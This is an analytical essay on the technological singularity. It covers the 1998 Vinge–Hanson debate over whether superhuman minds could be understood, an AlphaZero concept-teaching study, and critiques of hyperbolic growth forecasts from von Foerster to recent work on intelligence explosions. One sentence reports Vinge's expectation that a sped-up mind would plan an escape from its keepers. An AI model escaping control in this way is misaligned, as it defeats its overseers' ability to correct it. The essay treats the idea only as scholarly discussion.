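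Deep Blue's programmers could not predict all of its moves, but they understood how it chose them. Vinge claimed that people would be unable to predict what superhuman minds do, and would also fail to understand them even after seeing the results. If he was wrong about understanding, people who failed to foresee a change could at least study it afterwards and adapt.

To understand a mind can mean following its reasoning, grasping its ideas well enough to use them on a new problem, or knowing what it is like to have its experiences. Bostrom granted in 1998 that humans might never know what posthuman experiences are like. If posthumans filled the universe with the most intense pleasure possible, he wrote, unaltered humans might have no idea how it felt, and in that sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He still thought people could predict much of what posthumans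 did and how they thought. The rest of the 1998 dispute was about whether people could follow superhuman reasoning and grasp its ideas.

### Goldfish and fast dogs

In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview for Wired magazine, Vinge compared the arrival of machines smarter than people to the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, and said that beyond that point things were "completely unknowable". In his favourite version of the comparison, which he gave in a 2008 interview published after his death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. A goldfish can learn that a shape behind the glass brings food, but however long it watches, it will not work out what a question is, or that other people may listen to the recording later.

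A superhuman mind might be ahead of people only because it is faster, in which case the goldfish is a poor comparison. In his 1993 essay, Vinge used a dog to show the difference between thinking faster and thinking better. He first imagined a human-like mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers and so lives through a thousand years in about 8 hours and 46 minutes of outside time. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. He expected such a mind to be formidable, since it would have years of its own time to plan an escape, but to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

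Vinge then imagined greatly speeding up a dog's brain, and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight. He clearly expected that the dog would gain a great deal of experience but no such insight. A strongly superhuman mind would be as far beyond a sped-up human as a human is beyond the sped-up dog. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence were about weak superhumanity, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

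An upload, a software copy of a particular person's brain, illustrates the limits of weak superhumanity. In the e-mail discussion that Finney and colleagues held after the symposium, Vinge wrote that people who merely ran faster as uploads would not become much greater within themselves. Even if they were immortal, they would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint". However, the outside world would still have to deal with a form of superhumanity.

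Vinge's dog analogy illustrates well a limit that extra time does not remove, but it is much weaker evidence that humans have a limit of the same kind. People in 1993 had much the same brains as people in 993, yet in the thousand years between they had developed calculus, genetics and the computer. Vinge's critics thought the weak point of his analogy was that people, unlike dogs, can achieve a great deal when given more time.

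### Hanson's reply

Hanson objected that the goldfish analogy ranks all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand another much higher on it. Theories of language, logic and computation instead distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Hanson thought that humans became general in this sense when they acquired language, perhaps because tribal life required them to keep track of what one person said about another. Animals have impressive skills but little ability to abstract from their experience or to tell others about it.

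On this view, goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot understand anything abstractly, so their failure is no guide to how a creature with general language would fare. Hanson allowed that the best account of some new minds might need concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop those concepts or have them explained. He gave the example of quantum computers, about which researchers had learned a great deal in a few years of serious work.

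His evidence from computers is less persuasive. He wrote that some "really stupid" programs can understand almost anything if people explain it in enough detail, and that CYC, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, needs less detail than most. But these programs store statements and draw inferences from them. If that is enough for understanding, people will no doubt understand superhuman minds too, but that kind of understanding may not help them much.

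Hanson also argued that an individual's limits do not bind humanity as a whole, because groups already manage systems that no member could manage alone. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A group can manage an aeroplane because engineers design it in parts. The people who build the engine need to know how much thrust the wing designers want, but not how the cabin lights work. Nobody knows whether a superhuman mind's reasons could be divided in this way. If they could not, specialists might each understand a piece while none of them could explain why the mind had reached its conclusion.

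### Universal computers and universal explainers

Sullivan gave a more mathematical reason for thinking that nothing lies beyond human understanding in principle. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple "universal" machine that, given suitable instructions and enough tape to write on, can carry out any calculation that any other machine of its kind can. A person with a rulebook, a pencil and enough paper can do the same work. If superhuman minds are computers too, Sullivan argued, they differ from people only in degree, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought that believing in such a difference above the human level was purely a matter of faith.

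Sullivan applied this to beings born with today's most advanced theorems wired into them, as a simple sense of number may be wired into people and dogs. Such a being might find the arithmetic of infinite quantities obvious, but human mathematicians have worked it out too, starting from brains that evolved to deal with small numbers. He thought the being would explore further and faster, but that "a liberal-minded cosmopolitan" with enough time and data could come to understand whatever it found. He admitted that if he was wrong, he might never know.

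The physicist David Deutsch later made a similar argument about explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", who can create and understand any explanation that any being could. In his view, people can use computers to make up for differences in speed and memory. He equates the claim that some explanations would still be out of reach with the claim that part of the world cannot be explained, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

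This last step needs further argument, because something can be natural and have an explanation that a particular creature cannot understand. A goldfish cannot understand the pump in its tank, but the pump is not supernatural. Deutsch can answer that people, unlike goldfish, can explain things, but this assumes that there is only one threshold, which people have already crossed. Vinge suspected that there were more. The universality of computation is a precise mathematical result about idealised machines with unlimited time and storage, but Deutsch's claim about explanation has no comparable proof.

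### When a lifetime is too short

Carrying out a calculation is also different from understanding it. Suppose a clerk works by hand through a text-generating neural network with 100 billion adjustable numbers. Each new word, or piece of a word, takes roughly two operations per number, or 200 billion in all. At one operation a second, without sleep, the clerk would need more than 6,000 years to get the first word. Sullivan's universality guarantees that the clerk could finish the calculation given enough time, but the clerk might still learn nothing about why the network produced that word.

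Some finished proofs are already too long for anyone to read. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published one in 2016, in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. The problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. It can be done up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The computer proof that it cannot takes up about 200 terabytes, or 200 trillion characters if we count a character as one byte. The reading time works out as follows:

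- At 250 words a minute and six characters a word, including the space, a person reads 1,500 characters a minute.
- In an eight-hour day, that comes to 720,000 characters.
- 200 trillion divided by 720,000 is about 278 million days, or roughly 760,000 years.

Mathematicians know that the computer divided all the possible colourings into cases for this proof, and they understand why ruling out every case settles the matter. But the proof gives no memorable reason why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the list of cases.

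A weakly superhuman mind could produce the same difficulty even if none of its thoughts were deep. An upload that ran a million times faster than a person and wrote 1,000 words of notes in each of its own days would write a billion words in one day of outside time. Even if every sentence were as clear as those in a good newspaper, a person reading eight hours a day would need almost 23 years to read them all. The upload could write a summary, but the reader would have to trust that it had left out nothing important.

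Memory is a further obstacle, since psychologists often estimate that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. Four items form six pairs, while fifty form 1,225. A person can write down all of those pairs but still can't see at a glance how they fit together. People partly get around this limit by grouping many items into one concept. A strong chess player sees a castled king behind its pawns as one familiar arrangement, while a beginner sees five or six separate pieces.

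Packing helps the universalists' case, since a superhuman mind would also be finite and would presumably have to pack its knowledge into concepts that it could teach. But each concept takes time to learn. If an idea depends on 20,000 concepts that no human has, and each takes a day to learn, a student needs about 55 years before starting on the idea itself. Dividing the concepts among 20,000 students would take one day, but none of them would understand the idea. The universalists could therefore be right, and there could still be a great deal that no living person will ever understand. Sullivan accepted something similar when he allowed that beings who think a thousand times faster might arise and "swamp us all".

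### How well an insect knows us

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the e-mail discussion, asked for much less than full understanding. His post, which Finney and colleagues include in their selection, addressed the comparison people sometimes make that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. He pointed out that insects' failure to understand people proves little, since they probably do not understand anything in the human sense of the word. The analogy is useful only when applied to what insects do have. A butterfly's instincts amount to a model of the world that guides it to flowers and away from predators, so the question is whether this model works about as well for people as for everything else.

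Finney thought that insects' simple ways of dealing with humans worked reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is also the right policy towards people, who sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time with no idea of what humans are thinking. He concluded that people might correctly predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to appreciating the full power of posthuman thought.

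Finney's examples are successes, but the same model has also failed badly. A butterfly that flees from an approaching hand has no defence against a farmer who ploughs up its meadow or sprays it from the air, because its instincts don't connect these dangers with the large animal it avoids. Insects also got their models through many generations of natural selection. People dealing with the first superhuman mind would not have had that time to adapt. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect partial knowledge, but it does not show that this would include what people most need to know.

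### Vinge's softer claim

In his 1998 reply, Vinge granted that Hanson's contention was important: a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against it. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and acknowledged that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. He defended only the milder claim, that progress would become less understandable, as "very credible".

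Vinge even described a superhuman that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Consciousness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind, and people depend on the rest for many things, including much of their creativity. He suggested that a superhuman might be built the same way on a larger scale, borrowing Marvin Minsky's picture of a mind as a society of many simple agents. An enormous society of agents could gather and compare vast amounts of information, while the agent at the top, which made the decisions, would be no deeper than a human being. The whole creature would seem "a lot like a human", but with extraordinarily good intuition.

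People could probably hold a conversation with a superhuman mind, but they might not learn much about its reasons. Someone who recognises an old friend in a crowd cannot usually say how, because recognition happens unconsciously. If the superhuman mind's best ideas also came to it as hunches, it might be unable to explain them even to itself. Vinge also took seriously the opposite possibility, writing in reply to Nielsen that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence at all and might take it for another force of nature.

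On 7 September 1998, Hanson wrote to the list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the milder "qualitatively less understandable". He also granted that some future styles of thinking might differ radically from ours. His main concern was now timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that a billion more years of technical progress could produce a world that is very hard to picture. But Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades and a transformation on that scale only a few years later, and Hanson wanted an argument for this speed. Nine days later, after they had largely settled their disagreement about understanding, Hanson complained that Vinge's concept was too loose to discuss.

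Vinge later returned to stronger language. After he retired from teaching, he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the post-singularity world would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". He told Orban that he believed more strongly than most people that nobody can see past the event horizon, but added that this might not matter in practice, because people might become smarter on the way. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had made this point to him in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything in Vinge's account except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected the whole transition to be quite clear to him.

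Michael Lorrey, who also posted to the 1998 list, concluded that the singularity is a horizon that nobody ever reaches, because it moves away as the observer grows more capable. In a reply included by Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. He also doubted that someone who went through that change would still be the same person afterward. Moravec's point does not change the situation for people who stay as they are.

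### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

All of these arguments were made before there was an example of superhuman knowledge to examine. Chess programs have since provided one, in a narrow field. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may have found ideas that people had missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Tom McGrath and colleagues tried to extract such ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

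AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of all such lists, so a position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. They found candidate concepts by looking for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from lines it had considered and rejected. They then discarded most of the candidates, keeping only those that could be taught and were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this student then chose better moves in new positions of the same type.

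Four leading grandmasters then took part in three rounds. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated several of the concepts. Next they saw how AlphaZero would have continued in such positions. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, so they had to work out from the moves what the positions had in common. All four did better in the last round than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

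The grandmasters' improvement after seeing AlphaZero's moves supports Hanson's view that people can learn concepts from a mind better than their own, at least in a field they already know well. However, the study was small. Each grandmaster saw only a dozen or so positions per round, so one extra correct answer could raise a score by about 8 percentage points. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier positions in the last round. A player who finds the right move may also be using a different idea from the one in the network.

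The conclusion is also limited because the researchers chose concepts that a weaker program had been able to learn from a few examples, so it is not very surprising that strong humans could learn some of them too. The candidates they discarded may have been meaningless or may have been hard to teach. If AlphaZero has knowledge that no grandmaster could learn, this method would tend to filter it out before any grandmaster saw it.

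### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can be certain that a result is true without understanding why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why it was true, which they could not learn from the computer's work.

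A superhuman mathematician could put people in this position far more often. For example, a machine might write 700 papers of new mathematics, each with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step.

When the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, a fairly small program has checked that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The person who runs the program does not need to understand the theorem. Somebody still has to read the definitions and the theorem's statement to make sure that the right statement was proved, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof. People could therefore safely rely on a theorem whose proof no one had followed. They would know that it was true, but they might not be able to adapt the method to another problem or see which related statements were likely to hold.

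Superhuman mathematics of this sort would fit Vinge's phrase "qualitatively less understandable", but it would be more certain than most human work. People might still be able to understand the 700 imagined papers, since a new human proof can also take specialists months to absorb. If each paper took one specialist a week, a single reader would need more than 13 years, but a hundred could finish in seven weeks. If the machine produced 700 papers every week, keeping up would take 700 specialists working full time.

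## What growth curves can and cannot say about a singularity

After Vinge softened his claim about understanding, he and Hanson still disagreed, mainly about speed. Arguments about speed usually rely on a growth curve. Some of these curves, unlike compound interest, reach infinity on a specific date. Researchers have calculated such dates for world population, economic output and computing power.

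### How a quantity can become infinite by a fixed date

Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow exponentially. If x is the balance and r the rate, then dx/dt = rx, so the balance grows in proportion to its size. At 2 per cent a year, it doubles about every 35 years. After a thousand years it is nearly 500 million times the original deposit, but it is still finite, as it will be at every later date.

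Now suppose that the rate of interest rises in proportion to the balance. The growth rate is then kx instead of r, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes dx/dt = k·x². The easiest way to solve it is to follow 1/x instead of x:

1. The rate of change of 1/x is −(1/x²)·dx/dt, which equals −k.
2. So 1/x falls in a straight line from its starting value: 1/x(t) = 1/x0 − kt.
3. Turning this upside down gives x(t) = x0/(1 − k·x0·t).

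The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(k·x0), and x becomes infinite. This is a *finite-time singularity*. Since k·x0 is the initial growth rate, a quantity that starts out growing at 2 per cent a year becomes infinite after 1/0.02, or 50, years.

| Years from start | Fixed 2% growth | Growth rate proportional to size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
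| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

On the second curve, each doubling takes half the remaining time (25 years, then 12½, then 6¼), so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. After ten years the two curves differ by about 2 per cent, so someone with rough data could easily mistake one for the other.

A less steep curve can also reach infinity. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses a general form in which the growth rate is s·x^B, where s and B are constants. Setting B = 0 gives exponential growth, and B = 1 gives the case above. Any B greater than zero leads to infinity after 1/(B × the initial growth rate) years, so a smaller B only postpones the date. But growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date, as in the double-exponential solutions of a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Roodman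 mentions. Evidence that growth has been speeding up therefore does not by itself show that a singularity lies ahead.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published the best-known forecast of this kind in the journal Science. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three researchers suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at producing food and fending off dangers. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got

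N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the curve derived above. It becomes infinite late in 2026, with a margin of error of 5½ years either way. The choice of Friday 13 November was a joke, since it would be von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) assured readers that he did not really expect an infinite population.

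The date has passed. The table compares the formula's values for the middle of each year with the World Bank figures in FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For 33 years the real population was slightly ahead of the forecast. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) also reports that the population fell behind around 1993.

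The mechanism had failed much earlier. According to Our World in Data, population growth peaked at 2.2 per cent a year in 1962 and 1963 and has since halved. The formula required a growth rate of only about 1.6 per cent at that time, but the rate had to keep rising. The actual rate fell below the required one in about 1975. Because the population was already ahead of the curve, the curve took almost two more decades to catch up. During those years, the forecast would have looked accurate to anyone who checked it only against population totals.

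Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that larger societies would find ways to feed themselves, but wrong to assume that people would keep turning greater productive power into more children. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes how this pattern reversed over the last century or so, as women in most of the world had fewer children while material standards rose. There was also a biological limit. By mid-2025, the formula required the population to double in about eight months, less time than a pregnancy takes. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, thinks that the mathematics was sound and that the mistake was to treat a passing demographic pattern as a timeless law.

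The formula is also least reliable near the date it predicts for the singularity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives it from a growth equation containing the term e^(Ky), where y is the population and K measures how strongly people help one another to multiply. The derivation replaces e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky, which is accurate only while Ky is small, but y becomes large as the singularity approaches. Keeping the full term would not slow the growth, since e^(Ky) is larger than 1 + Ky.

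The method does no better with newer data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1/N against time, which should give a straight line if the formula is right. The data from about 1800 to 2000 nearly fit a straight line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 they depart from it. The years before 1700 fit a much slower curve, which becomes infinite in 3130. Von Foerster and his colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted their doomsday to within 110 years, but a prediction from Yakovenko's earlier curve would have missed it by more than a thousand years.

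Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That forecast already looks too low, because the World Bank's figure for 2025 is only about 15 million below the peak and the population has been growing by roughly 75 million a year.

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic data both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, which they interpreted as an abrupt change to a new regime. Because population growth had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years before that date, they concluded that the transition had probably begun. That is reasonable, but it makes the date much less informative. A model that predicts an infinite value at some date must stop applying by then, but the prediction doesn't show how much sooner the model will fail or what will happen instead.

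### Computers that speed up their own improvement

Yudkowsky applied the same mathematics to computers in his essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). Suppose that computer speeds double every two years while humans do the research. Once computers as capable as humans take over, the next doubling takes them two years of their own time, which is still two years of outside time. They then run twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year of outside time, the next takes six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, as in the series Chalmers later used for machines that design their successors. Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's passage in Finney and colleagues' 1998 discussion and called it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

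Hanson had already raised one difficulty in his contribution to the symposium. People make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. For example, students learn the most valuable ideas early, and a factory's productivity usually rises more slowly as its workers gain experience. Computers had also made engineers much more capable, but design tasks had become harder too, and chips had not improved any faster.

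We can add this to Yudkowsky's series by supposing that each doubling needs more work than the one before:

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5 years … | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.125 years … | Infinite after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2 years … | Exponential growth |
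| 3 times as much | 2, 3, 4.5 years … | Progress slows down |

Diminishing returns prevent runaway progress only if each doubling of capability takes at least twice as much work as the last. For computer chips, the work has grown much more slowly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over about 20 doublings, that is an increase of only about 15 per cent per doubling. If every doubling of chip power had also doubled the effective number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply.

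Hanson's appeal to the historical record is stronger than his point about diminishing returns. He observed that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware. He also did not think anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if twice as many people worked on computers the following year. Damien Sullivan added that computers already help to improve computers, because engineers use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. He expected more of this feedback but saw no reason why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

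Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument or a plausible scenario. He said he had no grounds for assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He also called the scenario pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He thus gave up the four-year date but kept the claim that growth would be explosive. Positive feedback alone does not establish that claim, since compound interest is also positive feedback and never becomes infinite.

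Yudkowsky's better answer to the historical record was that people did an essential part of the work throughout, and his scenario begins when they no longer do. The dispute then depends on what happens to growth as machines take over more of the tasks, which economists have studied in some detail.

### Growth modes and the long history of output

The longest data series are for gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Scholars have to guess most of the early figures. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with about 4 million people each living on the equivalent of $400 a year, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

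Hanson (2000) described the past two million years as a sequence of exponential growth modes. Output doubled roughly every 200,000 years or more in the hunting mode, about every 900 years in the farming mode, and about every six years in the industrial mode. Each new mode was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the last. If another mode followed this pattern, output would double every week or two.

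None of Hanson's modes leads to infinity on its own, but Roodman notes that an endless cascade of them would. In the older modes, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, or around eight doublings, before the next mode took over. Eight doublings of six years each take about half a century. In a mode 150 times as fast, they take about four months, and after another such speedup, about a day. The total time stays finite, as in Yudkowsky's series. But the pattern is based on only three modes, and therefore two transitions, and Hanson considered it weak evidence. It also doesn't show what would drive the new mode, though he has since argued that uploads could.

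Roodman fitted a single equation to the whole period. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. One term covers steady gains or losses, such as depreciation, and another covers random shocks, such as a plague or an early invention, which can shift everything that follows. When he ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE, output exploded before 3000 BCE in one simulated history, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE.

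He estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raised its growth rate by nearly half. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure assumes the equation is correct.

Roodman refitted his growth model to the data up to various dates and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was surprisingly high, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier pattern. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low.

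In a rough calculation that ignores the random shocks, an explosion 28 years after 2019 implies that the economy was already growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Putting that rate into the same formula moves the explosion to around 2069. The date therefore depends heavily on whether one starts from the size of the economy or from its recent growth rate.

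Roodman does not expect output to become infinite either. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and could collapse as well as take off, for instance if growth destroyed natural resources it depended on. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a machine. A larger economy can support more people and research, and the resulting ideas make it larger still. Standard models produce steady growth mainly because economists assume that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate.

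Von Foerster's forecast relied on a link between output and population that has since broken, and this weakens Roodman's forecast too. Richer societies no longer turn their extra income into larger families. Machines that could do research might restore the link, because a society could then use its output to buy more researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a great acceleration. But this argument depends on what such machines could do, which cannot be determined from a data series that ends in 2019.

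### Tasks that hold growth back

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for signs of the change in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that everything depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that the price of computing falls to a hundredth of its former level relative to everything else:

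- With an elasticity of 2, firms switch to computing on such a scale that their spending on it rises a hundredfold relative to their spending on other inputs.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy more computing, but their relative spending on it falls to a tenth, because they still need the other inputs.

In the first case, the fastest-improving part of the economy comes to dominate, and overall growth accelerates. In the second, its share of the economy keeps shrinking, however fast it improves. Nordhaus therefore tested whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether capital was taking a larger share of income, and whether information technology was becoming a larger share of capital. Most of his tests gave evidence against an approaching singularity. A few trends were moving in the direction a singularity would require, but too slowly to bring one near.

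These tests are useful because they could have succeeded and anyone can repeat them. But they detect a change only after it has reached the national accounts. Nordhaus's data also predate the recent language models, and the elasticity might change if machines became able to do work that previously only people could do.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examine that possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat production as many tasks, which machines take over one after another. If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the ones machines cannot do come to determine how fast the economy can grow.

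A small version of the model shows how strong this effect can be. Let machines do a share β of the tasks at level M, while people do the rest at level H. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (β/M + (1 − β)/H).

As M grows without limit, β/M approaches zero and output approaches H/(1 − β). If M and H start equal and machines do half of the tasks, output can at most double, however good the machines become. The limit is a tenfold increase at 90 per cent of the tasks and a hundredfold increase at 99 per cent, and it disappears only when machines do all of them.

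The last few tasks therefore matter out of all proportion to their number. Aghion and his co-authors show that steady growth can continue during a long period of automation, because the remaining tasks take up a growing share of total spending. They also show that complete automation can produce either of two kinds of singularity. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, while in the second, output becomes infinite at a definite date. Which kind occurs depends on whether machines replace people only in producing goods or also in producing ideas.

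This model gives some support to both sides of the 1998 argument. Hanson and Sullivan were right that faster computers need not bring faster growth while people still do an essential task, and Yudkowsky was right that growth in that period is a poor guide to what would happen once people no longer did any. The model cannot predict whether some task will remain impossible to automate. It might be a physical task, such as waiting for a crop to ripen, or one that people insist on having another person do.

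### Does the feedback in AI research sustain itself?

In 2025 and 2026, economists were applying these ideas to AI research itself, where machines might replace researchers well before they replaced everyone else. In September 2026, Cunningham and others asked whether the feedback in such research sustains itself or dies away.

The table for Yudkowsky's series gives the condition in its simplest form. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and its AI systems do all of its research. Each time they make their software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, it takes less time, and progress accelerates. If it needs more, progress slows down even though no human is holding it back.

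This version assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI systems that do research also need chips to test their ideas, and running more of these systems does not supply more chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily these laboratories could substitute research labour for computing power.

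Their two models led to opposite conclusions. In the first, labour and computing power were good substitutes, so a laboratory with many more researchers could keep speeding up on the same chips. The second accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as AI models grow. In that model, labour and computing power were complements, and extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Data from four companies over eleven years are very little to go on in choosing between the two. Any estimate is also based on human researchers, and AI researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments.

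The possible outcomes therefore still range from a brief spurt to runaway growth. Even self-sustaining feedback would eventually reach a limit, because a fixed number of chips cannot do an infinite amount of useful work. The practical effect would depend on how far software could improve before then. If it could become only ten times as efficient, the explosion would end after little more than three doublings, whereas a millionfold improvement would allow about 20, and the world could look very different by the end. A growth equation with no upper limit leaves out the difference between these cases.

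### What a growth rate leaves out

Even if economists could forecast output correctly, they would know only the total, not how it would be divided. Imagine an economy that produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of land and capital receive 40. Output then rises tenfold, to 1,000. If the workers' share stays at 60 per cent, they receive 600. If it falls to 6 per cent, they still receive 60, and the owners receive 940. The growth curve is the same in both cases. It also doesn't show who the owners are, who might be a few families, every citizen through a public fund, or a company that nobody effectively controls.

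The total does not show who makes the decisions either. A country could grow by 30 per cent a year under an elected government, under a dictator, or with machines making choices that officials no longer understand. Much of the extra output might also consist of chips and power stations that machines build to make more chips and power stations. Official statistics would count these as investment, even if people's lives hardly changed.

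Output could also grow slowly while people's lives changed completely. In the 1998 exchange, Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", with minds joining and separating as tasks required. A science fiction writer could no longer tell stories about such a world, so it would count as a singularity in Vinge's most basic sense. Yet that world might organise work much as firms and markets do now, only somewhat more efficiently. Sullivan remarked that an economist might observe "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

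## Why social effects are harder to forecast than technical progress

Forecasting ownership, work or government directly, instead of total output, raises two problems that are older than concerns about superhuman minds. First, what people learn changes how they live, and nobody can know today what people will learn later. Second, people act on the forecasts they hear, which changes what happens.

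### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument from the growth of knowledge in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which one can work out its future course. One of his main examples was Marx, who held that capitalism must break down and give way to socialism. In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) takes the steps from Popper's preface:

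1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because resources were finite. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day, but he could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

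The argument depends mostly on step 2. Suppose an institute publishes a detailed report on next year's mathematics. If the report contains the proof of a new theorem, mathematicians have that proof this year, so it is no longer one of next year's discoveries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held more generally that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. If that is right, a superintelligence could perhaps foresee what people will discover, but it could not foresee its own discoveries, so it could not predict its own society's future any more than we can predict ours.

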